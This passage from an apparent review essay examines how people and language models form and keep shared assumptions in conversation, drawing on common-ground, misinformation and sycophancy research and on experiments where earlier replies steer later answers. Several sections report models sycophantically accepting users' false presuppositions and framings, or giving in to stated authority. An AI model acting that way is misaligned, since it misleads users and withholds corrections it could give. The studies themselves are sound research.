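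Liu and colleagues connect this with conceptual pacts and suggest that listeners keep an interpretation until enough uncertainty has built up. However, they did not measure how human listeners revise their interpretations. Their training also pushed the flexible rule towards an average ρ of 0.15, so the final value of 0.148 is to be expected. The two signals may also largely measure the same thing, because an ambiguous message spreads its probability widely and so rarely clashes much with any interpretation.

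The formula helps distinguish caution from lock-in. If a listener's ρ is fixed at 0.15, five messages in a row that point elsewhere leave 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the old interpretation. This listener changes slowly, but at the same rate at turn 50 as at turn 5. Lock-in would require ρ to fall without justification as the conversation went on.

### From names to beliefs

A serious objection to using any of this as evidence about beliefs is that people may give up names more easily than beliefs. The director who says "the ice skater" doesn't think the card shows an ice skater, and a pair that switches from "the wrench" to "the leg" hasn't discovered that it was wrong, because a name only has to make clear which picture is meant. Someone who gives up the belief that high prices are driving customers away has to admit a mistake, and may have to drop a discount scheme as well.

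Garrod and Anderson partly close this gap. They argue that each kind of description in the maze game came with a different mental model of the maze. A player who thinks in rows can easily say "third row, two along", while a player who sees the maze as a network of paths has to count steps. In their words, a mental model "makes the world intelligible and limits our conceptions of it".

A model of this sort also affects what people infer. If Ann stands to the right of Ben in a line, and Ben to the right of Carla, then Ann must be to the right of Carla, but this need not follow if they sit around a circular table. So a pair that agrees on how to describe a layout may also be agreeing on which conclusions to draw from it, which is close to sharing a frame. But the players had no false belief to give up, and half of them changed their preferred kind of description between games.

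In *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), Higgins and Rholes had students describe a man to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the audience, and their own memories and impressions of him later shifted the same way. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such shift. So wording chosen for a partner can change what a speaker believes. Higgins and Rholes did not test whether the new belief was hard to correct.

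People can keep relying on information after it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When readers then answered questions about the fire, many still drew on the paint and gas, for instance to explain the smoke, even when they remembered the correction.

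Johnson and Seifert also varied when the correction came. Some readers saw it straight after the false report, and others saw it later. Both groups relied on the false report about as much as each other. If people kept relying on it mainly because they had already based many later conclusions on it, the early correction should have worked better.

Readers relied less on the paint and gas when the reports also gave them another cause, such as evidence of arson. A retraction alone leaves the fire unexplained, so people may go back to the old cause. The same could happen in the shop if someone says only "It may not be the prices after all," because the fall in sales is then unexplained. Adding that "the checkout broke in the month when sales began to fall" would supply another cause.

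Later work gives the length hypothesis more support. A meta-analysis of 32 studies of the effect, with 6,527 participants, found that corrections did not, on average, completely remove the influence of false information, though the remaining influence was small (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020). Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim several times or when the correction came later. The finding about delay does not fit easily with Johnson and Seifert's result. The finding about repetition fits the hypothesis better, because assumptions tend to recur in long conversations.

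Some of this persistence could be reasonable. A reader who suspects that the first report had some basis, or that the retraction is mistaken, should keep some belief in the original claim. The effect looks more like an error when readers say they accept the correction but still attribute the smoke to the paint.

The readers in these experiments hold real beliefs, but they mostly work alone, so they have no agreement to reopen and no partner to offend by changing their minds. People in the naming experiments do have a partner, but they aren't working from a false belief. A direct test would need pairs who agree on a false diagnosis, work from it for different lengths of time and then receive the same contrary evidence.

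### Groups and support chats

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so they often fail to bring out the facts that would change their minds. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. The full set of facts favoured one candidate, and when every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups did, although the members together still had all the facts.

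This bias toward shared facts can arise simply because more people are able to mention them. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact known to all four has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. The imbalance will grow if members also prefer facts that support their first choice, but it exists even if they are all perfectly willing to change their minds.

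The shared-information bias therefore helps to explain why evidence comes late, but it reveals little about whether people resist that evidence once they have heard it. The shop owner may have known about the checkout at turn 5 and seen no reason to mention it while the conversation was about prices.

Support chats between people are the nearest human parallel to the shop. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied 200 chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system. They looked for friction, meaning disruptions caused by the two people having different ideas of what they share. In one chat, a helper assumed that the other person knew how to use "cd", the command for changing folders, and five turns passed before it became clear that they didn't. In another, a helper suggested trying a command,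 and the other person typed the word "try" as part of it. The error message exposed the misunderstanding.

Friction was common even in successful chats. By the paper's counts, it occurred in 30 of the 59 chats that solved the problem and 30 of the 52 that made no progress, although some percentages in the text differ slightly. Chats with friction averaged 49 turns, compared with 29 for those without. Longer chats give people more chances to misunderstand each other, and resolving misunderstandings adds turns, so the difference doesn't show that assumptions become harder to revise with time.

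The researchers also checked how often people got an answer when they noticed a problem and asked the other person to clear it up. In a sample of 70 chats, 17 of 75 such requests went unanswered where the pair made progress, and 11 of 36 where they made none. These numbers are small, and a hard technical problem could lead to both ignored questions and failure. Still, even in the chats that made progress, more than a fifth of these requests got no answer.

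## Whether language models build common ground or presume it

The pairs who matched tangram figures came to use the same names for them, and could rely on those names because they had checked that both partners meant the same figure by each one. A chat model might pick up a user's words without checking that they share a meaning. Researchers have tested copying words and checking meaning separately, and models do much better at copying.

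### Copying a partner's style

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, talk to itself about what makes a day good. They told 17 copies to write in different styles and paired each copy with every other one, which gave 124 usable conversations. For each grammatical structure in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. Because some structures are common in any conversation, they also checked the first half of an unrelated conversation for comparison.

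For structures of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within the same conversation (coefficient 0.198, e^0.198 ≈ 1.22). In 650 phone calls between people, they were about 26% higher by the same method (coefficient 0.228). In another 506 conversations between two of the styles, the speakers grew more alike throughout, with the largest change near the start.

Kandra and colleagues avoid calling this alignment because GPT-4o has no explicit representation of how its partner writes. They suggest that it bases each reply on the earlier conversation, which it can read word for word.

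Models sometimes copy more than people do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and texts by people learning English. They had 16 open models from Google and Meta write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards, and compared these with the original lines. For length, they used this measure, where a and b are the lengths of a reply and of the message before it:

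similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Blevins and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection. They scored how closely a reply matched the length of the previous message, so that a 10-word reply to a 10-word message scores 1 and a 30-word reply scores 0.5. In 62.5% of the combinations, the models matched length significantly more closely than the original speakers had, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of the previous message's words. Some of the matches on other measures mean little. For example, one model matched its partner on words such as "some" and "many" partly because it seldom used them and most of the messages it answered contained none.

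Models trained as chat assistants generally copied less than models that had only learned to predict text, but they repeated names more than people did. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models copy because they learn to predict documents, which often have one author and a consistent style. Copying could help keep a user's wording in a conversation. But the shop model could write "pricing problem" twenty times just because the owner wrote it once, so repetition is weak evidence that a model has accepted what the wording implies.

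### Agreeing on names

Copying a partner's name for an object isn't enough to agree on it, because both partners have to use the name for the same object. Zeng and colleagues tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a task in which a director described 12 baskets in order and a matcher had to find them among 16. Four rounds were completed by 89 pairs: 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and 39 mixed pairs. With each round, the human pairs matched baskets more accurately and used fewer words.

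The AI pairs placed 92% of the baskets correctly in the first round and 77% in the fourth. They started out using about three times as many words as the human pairs and did not use fewer as the rounds went on. After placing a basket, a human matcher would type "done", while GPT-5.2 might name the "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket" and describe its handles.

Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, starting at 85% and dropping by about 15 percentage points a round. One reason was that GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. It also kept adding new words to its descriptions. Some people asked it clarifying questions at first and then gave up.

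Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground looks too strong in light of their follow-up tests. They ran the main experiment with the model's reasoning set to "none". With medium reasoning, two copies of the model scored 92%, 92%, 100% and 92% over the four rounds. One basket is worth about 8 percentage points, so they made at most about one mistake a round and had little room to improve. The researchers ran each follow-up test no more than twice, but the fall in accuracy in the main experiment may well depend on the reasoning setting. The descriptions stayed long even with medium reasoning.

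*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in accuracy. Pairs in the study described 10 tangram figures five times each. Pairs of GPT-5 copies chose the right figure 56% of the time in the first block of ten descriptions and 99% by the fourth block. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% over five blocks. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

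The human pairs also cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while the AI pairs only went from 58 to 56. The AI pairs reused more of their earlier wording than the human pairs did, so GPT-5 settled on descriptions that worked but barely shortened them.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one set of AI pairs got worse and the other got better.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
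|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning set to "none" | GPT-5, reasoning set to "low" |
| Roles | The same partner always describes | Partners take turns describing |
| Discussion | Free chat about each basket | One description, then a choice |
| Finding mistakes | Partners check with each other in the chat | Both partners see the right figure and the chosen one every time |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |

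The feedback probably matters a lot. In the tangram game, the transcript records which descriptions worked, so a model can do well by repeating them. In the basket game, the partners have to find out for themselves whether they understand each other. The shop conversation is more like the basket game because nobody tells the owner and the model whether their diagnosis is correct.

The human-AI pairs in the tangram game did badly even with feedback. When two people played together, 68% of their descriptions compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater. Only 5% of descriptions between AI partners did this, and most of the rest relied at least partly on geometry. GPT-5 was also no more likely to keep its wording after a description had worked for a human partner than after it had failed.

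Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and shorten them as the game went on. Pairs of GPT-5 and a person now used about as few words as human pairs and became more accurate, but still did much worse than human pairs. People took GPT-5 for a human 59% of the time, so the remaining gap was not simply a reaction to a partner that sounded like a machine. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need compatible ways of interpreting what they see.

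### Asking and confirming

People establish common ground partly through grounding acts, such as asking what someone meant or confirming that they understood. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues compared dialogue written by models with human conversations and found that the models were 77.5% less likely to include grounding acts and often presumed common ground instead, as Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) report in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. According to Zeng and colleagues, a 2025 study of real chat logs by Shaikh and colleagues found that models started grounding far less often than people did, and that early grounding failures predicted poor performance later.

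Newer models can produce many grounding acts. In the basket game, the instructions suggested that GPT-5.2 confirm things when necessary, and in some sessions it asked for confirmation at the end of every turn. But sometimes two copies would appear to clear up a misunderstanding, and the matcher would still choose the wrong basket. Counting grounding acts is therefore a poor test of common ground unless researchers also check whether the acts change what the model does next.

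*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle to check this. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a worker how to rebuild it from a set of 24 pieces. Forty people each played four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, half as helpers and half as workers. The same pieces reappeared in new arrangements, so pairs could benefit from what they had worked out earlier. In half of the sessions, the helper could see the worker's progress.

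The pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they did not improve from one puzzle to the next. In earlier studies, people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by asking and explaining more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead clarified less and repaired fewer misunderstandings when the helper couldn't see. In one such session, a person asked "is that right?" after placing a piece. GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece without asking what they had done.

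GPT-4.1 also failed to carry corrections forward. One person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to tell it again when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting a repair. This is a mild case, because a rotation that suits one pattern need not suit another, but it suggests that a model that easily accepts assumptions may also easily lose corrections.

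People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. As a worker, it referred to pieces by ID numbers, and some helpers began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Most of the phrases people used for the pieces also appeared in GPT-4.1's messages, whereas most of GPT-4.1's phrases appeared only in its own messages. So a frame can come from the model as well as from the user. If the shop model had suggested "pricing problem" first, the owner might have adopted the term. The study tested one model and had only ten people for each combination of role and view.

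### Questions that contain a false assumption

When a user takes something false for granted, a model has a clear reason to question it. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German about politicians who had supposedly appeared at another party's conference. In one, they asked whether the far-right AfD resented that its co-leader had held a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. He had not, so a good answer would say so. The researchers put each question to three models three times.

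Lachenmaier and colleagues used more believable falsehoods. They reversed the positions that four German parties had stated before the 2024 European election and wrote questions based on the reversed versions, such as whether voters had discovered that the CDU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency.

The table shows how often each model accepted or rejected the false assumption. The remaining answers were too vague to count as either.

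| Model | Odd events: accepted | Odd events: rejected | Party positions: accepted | Party positions: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 84.1% | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.0% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.5% | 2.4% | 64.1% | 10.4% |

GPT-4o rejected most of the odd events but fewer than half of the false party positions. People similarly accept ordinary assumptions more readily than strange ones. GPT-4o may also have had less information about the parties' positions, which would have made errors about them harder to recognize and correct.

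Lachenmaier and colleagues tested the models' knowledge by asking about each position directly. Among the loaded questions for which GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false version in all three attempts only 53% of the time. So it often had the right answer but failed to use it when the question assumed the opposite.

GPT-4o also answered direct questions correctly more often when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting someone to protect that person's self-image. A general tendency to answer yes would produce the same pattern on this test.

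The two studies didn't put their questions to people, so they don't show that models accept false presuppositions more often than people do. All three models date from 2024, and two were small by that year's standards.

### Accepting the user's description

Many frames contain no false statement that a researcher could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a longboarder who has had bad falls and nearly been hit by a car, and who asks how to become more fearless. A person replied that fear is a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence and so accepted that the problem was too much fear. Similarly, the shop model could give sensible advice on discounts without asking whether high prices are driving customers away.

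*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same research group, measures this behaviour. It defines framing sycophancy as adopting a user's framing without question, which leaves the user no chance to correct a flawed assumption. GPT-4o labels each reply 1 if it accepts the framing and 0 if it challenges it. The benchmark then subtracts the human reply's label from the model's for the same request and averages the differences. A score of 0 means the model accepts framings as often as people do. In a sample of 150 labels, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three human experts in at least 83% of cases.

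On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time on average, compared with 60% for people. The models also failed to challenge 86% of 3,777 statements collected from Reddit that make doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

These figures are the best evidence that models accept a framing more readily than people do, but they don't show how often the models should have objected. Some of the framings were probably fine, and strangers giving advice online may challenge people more than a colleague or friend would. Cheng and colleagues treat the human replies as a practical baseline and don't specify an ideal rate.

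They also found that the data companies use for preference training tends to reward socially sycophantic replies. This is relevant to the third premise of the lock-in hypothesis, that models treat shared assumptions as settled in the way people do. One objection to that premise was that a model has no effort or embarrassment to spare itself. GPT-5's long tangram descriptions support the objection about effort. But a model may still have learned from people's ratings to act as though it were sparing the user embarrassment.

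### Results for newer models

Researchers have studied framing less than open agreement. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 dealt with models openly endorsing a user's factual error, while only 11 dealt with models that carry on without correcting one. Models can rank differently on the two behaviours. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a test where users disputed its answers, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

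A model that agrees less openly with users may therefore still accept their framing. OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues report that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. GPT-5 does challenge some framings. When a user wrote that he felt he had a "psycho girlfriend", it suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels and asked what had been happening.

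A model that resists a misleading frame can also give in to other kinds of pressure. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested models as tutors. Some models weren't misled when a student switched the context of a problem, but gave in when the student cited an authority ("my notes say I'm right") or asked not to be told they were wrong.

Wording has a large effect on sycophancy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content phrased as a question, a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. The models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, unlike with the other three forms. This need not conflict with the results on loaded questions, which take the doubtful point for granted instead of asking about it.

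Bhalla and Gligorić tested some more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. They divided how often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it by how often it gives that answer when the user hints at the opposite, and used the base-10 logarithm of this ratio as the score. On Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3) and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (about 3.3). On debate questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view when the user sounded certain.

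Some newer models give much less weight to a user's stated opinion than others do. These scores don't measure whether they would also question an assumption the user never states, such as that customers can complete a purchase.

Wording also affects how well models acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. Earlier tests had found that even advanced models have trouble with this. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", and found that the problem shrank or disappeared with some phrasings. A model may therefore keep track of the owner's "the prices are probably too high" as an opinion in one conversation but not in another where the owner phrases it differently.

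### What this means for the third premise

On one reading of these results, models have a working equivalent of common ground. The GPT-5 pairs misunderstood each other at first but reached near-perfect accuracy by repeating descriptions that had worked. The transcript served much of the purpose that shared memory serves for people. GPT-4o also accepted believable assumptions more readily than absurd ones, as a person would. If this reading is right, the third premise is roughly correct. Models would treat an assumption as settled once it had proved useful, but they should also reconsider it when it stopped working, as people did when the piece they had called a leg didn't fit their toy animal.

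On the other reading, models skip the step in which a listener decides whether to accept what was said. They treat the user's description of a situation as already agreed. This would explain why models challenge framings less often than people do, and why GPT-4o didn't challenge false claims even when it had the knowledge to reject them. It would also explain how GPT-4.1 could say that it couldn't see a person's work and then give the next instruction anyway.

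The third premise would then be wrong as stated. People are reluctant to reopen an agreement, but in this case the model never made one. Lock-in could still occur because the earlier text influences the model's later replies. But the model may also easily drop a frame that it easily adopted. If it takes the owner's word about prices at turn 1, it might take the owner's word about the checkout as readily at turn 25. In that case the main mistake is not asking at turn 2 why the owner suspected the prices, and the length of the conversation has little to do with it.

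The evidence that models build a working equivalent of common ground mostly concerns names, in a game that showed both partners after every choice whether they had understood each other. The evidence that models skip the acceptance step concerns claims and descriptions of problems, which are closer to the frames in question. Models therefore seem more likely to presume a frame than to establish it with the user. But nearly all of that evidence concerns a model's first reply, and none of these studies tested how hard it was to change an accepted frame later.

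An experiment could help separate the two readings. In one version of the shop conversation, the model would ask about the price diagnosis at turn 2, and the owner would confirm it without giving any new reason. In another version of the same length, the model would start working on prices without asking. In both, the model would then receive the same news about the checkout. The explicit agreement should make the diagnosis harder to give up if models have something like common ground, but should make little difference if they skip acceptance.

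## How earlier turns steer a model's later answers

The shop model may never have agreed to the pricing diagnosis the way a person would, but its context still contains the dozen replies it has written, most of them about pricing. Those replies can change what it writes next even if nobody accepted them.

### From an earlier reply to the next word

Suppose the model wrote "High prices are probably driving customers away" at turn 2 and is about to write turn 26. Markers in the transcript show who wrote each message. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point in the text.

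These states pass through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at the end of the transcript reflects both the sentence from turn 2 and the news about the checkout. After the last layer, the model converts that state into a probability for every possible next token. The old sentence might make "Once" more likely as the first word ("Once you've fixed the checkout, we can launch the discount") and "Actually" less likely.

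A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so earlier turns can influence a later answer only through the text in the context. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of an earlier reply by changing it, keeping the rest of the conversation the same, and comparing the model's later answers.

### How one inserted word changes the next answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, the questions included whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong then paired each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, which gave 3,600 pairs.

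Armstrong gave the model the first question, an answer to it and then the second question. Armstrong prefilled the answer, inserting it as though the model had written it. The two versions of the conversation differed only in whether that answer was Yes or No.

To compare the two versions, Armstrong used log-odds. If p is the probability that the model answers Yes, the log-odds of Yes are ln(p / (1 − p)). The coupling of a pair is

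coupling = log-odds of a second Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of a second Yes after a first No

Suppose a model has a 73% chance of calling chess physically demanding after saying that it is a sport, and a 50% chance after saying that it isn't. The log-odds are ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0, in the first case and 0 in the second, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is about 1.0. With the same coupling, a model that was already 95% sure would move only to about 98%, so a strong coupling can leave the answer unchanged.

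The inserted word changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The change was often in the opposite direction from the first answer. The share of pairs in which a first Yes made a second Yes more likely (a positive coupling) ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the model.

A negative coupling can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. Some of the shifts may also have been justified. In the main version of the test, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. If that adult has just said that most politicians are honest, the model can reasonably predict that they also find politicians trustworthy. This justification is weaker when a model answers as itself, because an inserted Yes gives it no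 new information about chess. Armstrong repeated the test on six models with an ordinary assistant prompt, and the first answer still affected the second.

### A direction shared across topics

Armstrong also examined how the inserted word changed the models' internal states. For each question, the difference between the state just after Yes and the state just after No gives a direction in the space of possible states. If two questions had similar directions, an answer to one tended to push the answer to the other the same way. The correlation between this similarity and the coupling was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model. In models with random weights, the correlation was usually close to zero, so the pattern comes from training.

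Averaging the directions of many questions gives a single shared direction. Armstrong removed the information along it by resetting each state to a typical value on that direction:

new state = h − (h·u − m)u

Here h is the old state, u is the shared direction with length 1, h·u is how far the state lies along that direction, and m is the typical value of h·u for ordinary text. If h·u is 5 and m is 2, the edit moves the state back by 3 along u and changes nothing else. Later layers then can't use this direction to distinguish an earlier Yes from an earlier No.

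This edit left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of it in the instruction-trained models. So answers about chess and politicians affect later answers through much the same internal change.

Armstrong calls this a commitment direction, but it may only represent the difference between yes and no. A version with True and False also linked the direction to coupling, but that direction may likewise only represent the difference between the two answers. A frame such as "This is a pricing problem" doesn't answer a yes/no question, and it may affect the internal state differently.

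Removing the direction also had side effects. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose about fifteenfold. Most of this damage came from editing the first token in the context, where many models store unusually large values. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by 10% in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-trained models. But two small Qwen3 models still reversed their answers to more than a third of standalone questions. Armstrong therefore advises against using the edit on a task without testing it there first.

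The same internal change can have different effects on the next answer. Armstrong shifted the model's internal state a fixed distance along the shared direction and found that the answers to some second questions moved towards Yes and others towards No. The effect depended much more on the second question than on the first.

The effect also depended on model size. Ten attention heads were enough to produce all of it in the three smallest instruction-trained models, while the top ten produced only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 billion parameters or more. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, switching from the survey prompt to the assistant prompt raised the share of positive couplings from 12% to 81%. A test of how earlier answers steer a model may therefore give a different result when the model has a different role.

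### Replacing replies in longer conversations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied longer conversations in which the models had written the earlier replies themselves. The user presented 627 tasks, including maths problems, database queries, code and summaries, either in one message or piece by piece over several turns. All five models did worse when they received the task in pieces.

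| Model | Fall in average score (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Grok 4.5 scored highest when it got the whole task at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped least when the task came in pieces. These drops don't show that earlier replies cause the lower scores, because a model may also answer too soon or lose track of a detail.

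To isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages from each finished conversation, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools. They fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained drafts worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies.

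On tasks graded pass or fail, the change raised the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Of the 595 conversations that had failed, 303 (50.9%) now succeeded, but 195 (14.7%) of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed.

The gain doesn't seem to come from the model having less text to read. Li and colleagues checked this in 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and by 0.069 with the short ones. The lengths matched only approximately, since models process tokens and not words.

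Luck could be another explanation, since a model that fails once may succeed when it tries again. In 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers also had the model rewrite its final reply with its earlier replies intact. Neutral replacements scored about 0.36 higher than these reruns, so luck was not the main explanation in those conversations. Nobody has run the same check on the other four models.

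Next, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score.

That figure overstates the effect because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If simply rerunning a conversation raised its score 10% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one improvement in 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of conversations. Averaged over the conversations, 31.5% of the single replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. A comparison with reruns of Qwen3-14B still found a modest benefit, with 57 of 219 replacements doing better than the rerun and 35 doing worse.

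A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no effect on how influential it was. In the shop, the model's first remark about prices could therefore influence turn 26 as much as its latest table of discounts. The researchers could identify the influential replies only afterwards, by replacing replies and seeing what happened.

In these tasks the user kept adding requirements, whereas in the shop conversation the user gave evidence against something both sides had accepted. The replays also kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user would be unlikely to write the same messages after a string of replies that just read "Acknowledged". Replacing the model's replies this way in the shop transcript would remove the margin calculations but keep the owner's remark that the prices are probably too high. The method therefore measures only the model's contribution to a shared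 frame. Other researchers have described harm from a model's own replies as context pollution or conversational inertia.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of questions about videos, comes closer to testing whether earlier replies weaken the effect of evidence. It reports that when earlier replies stayed in the context, the final answers of all seven models depended less on the video frames that contained the evidence. In another test, planting a wrong earlier answer made all six models less accurate, by 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for the small model Qwen3-VL-8B.

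Replacing the replies with a neutral "Noted." helped four of the six. But it cut the accuracy of another small model, Kimi-VL-A3B, from 20.8% to 7.9%, mostly because the model continued the pattern and answered "Noted." itself on 2,126 of 3,218 questions.

### Behaviour that repeats from turn to turn

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that has behaved in a certain way tends to do so again. They looked at factual errors, refusals and sycophancy in simulated conversations made up of similar questions.

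They first described each conversation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. Here there are two states: the reply shows the behaviour or it doesn't. Simhi and colleagues added the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

persistence = P(behaviour | behaviour before) + P(no behaviour | no behaviour before)

The influence of a model's previous reply can be measured by adding the probability that it repeats a behaviour it has just shown to the probability that it avoids a behaviour it has just avoided. If the previous reply makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability p either way, and the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1. On one set of questions that models often refuse, the models refused again 90% of the time after a refusal and complied again 67% of the time after complying, so the sum was 1.57. For factual errors it was only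 about 1.1.

In the other approach, the researchers averaged the models' internal states when a behaviour was present, averaged those when it was absent, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angles ranged from about 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and from about 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors.

Across three open models and six sets of questions, the angle and the persistence score correlated at 0.78. Simhi and colleagues suggest that a wide angle might trap a model in its current behaviour, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show cause. The 18 results also cluster by behaviour, with refusals high on both measures. The correlation could arise because refusing is a clear-cut behaviour, while factual errors come in many kinds.

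A bigger problem is that consecutive questions were similar. If five requests in a row ask for something dangerous, a model with no memory of earlier turns would probably refuse all five. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the sum for the same refusal set fell from 1.57 to 1.09, while the angles hardly changed. They take this as a sign that earlier behaviour carries over mainly when a conversation stays on one topic. But persistence would also fall if similar questions tended to get similar answers regardless of what came before.

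They partly addressed this by asking Llama-3.1-8B the same question after different earlier behaviour. The two probabilities from this test add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, so earlier behaviour does seem to influence later behaviour, but probably less than the main figures suggest.

A Markov chain of this kind also can't represent growing resistance. With a persistence of 1.57, the influence of any one state shrinks to 57% of its previous size at each turn, so after five turns about 6% of the original influence remains. When the researchers allowed for longer histories, states two and three turns back still had some influence, though less than the most recent one.

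### Common ground or self-consistency

The shop model might keep the pricing diagnosis because it and the owner both accepted it, which is the common-ground explanation. It might also keep the diagnosis out of self-consistency, simply because it wrote it, whether or not the owner agreed.

Armstrong's results show that an earlier answer can steer a later one without common ground. The user never accepted the inserted Yes or No and never asked the model to be consistent. *AMEL* (2026) found a similar effect when models judged a series of items. After a run of mostly "no" verdicts, a model became more likely to answer "no" to the next item, although no user had expressed an opinion. The effect was stronger on items the model had been unsure about.

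In one version of the city-latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues left the second model's advice blank. Gemma then never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence in that answer ended 0.21 too high. Another test, in which Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, showed that it wasn't just copying. It changed the visible answer in 8.8% of cases when that answer was its own, but in 74.5% when the researchers had swapped it for the wrong one.

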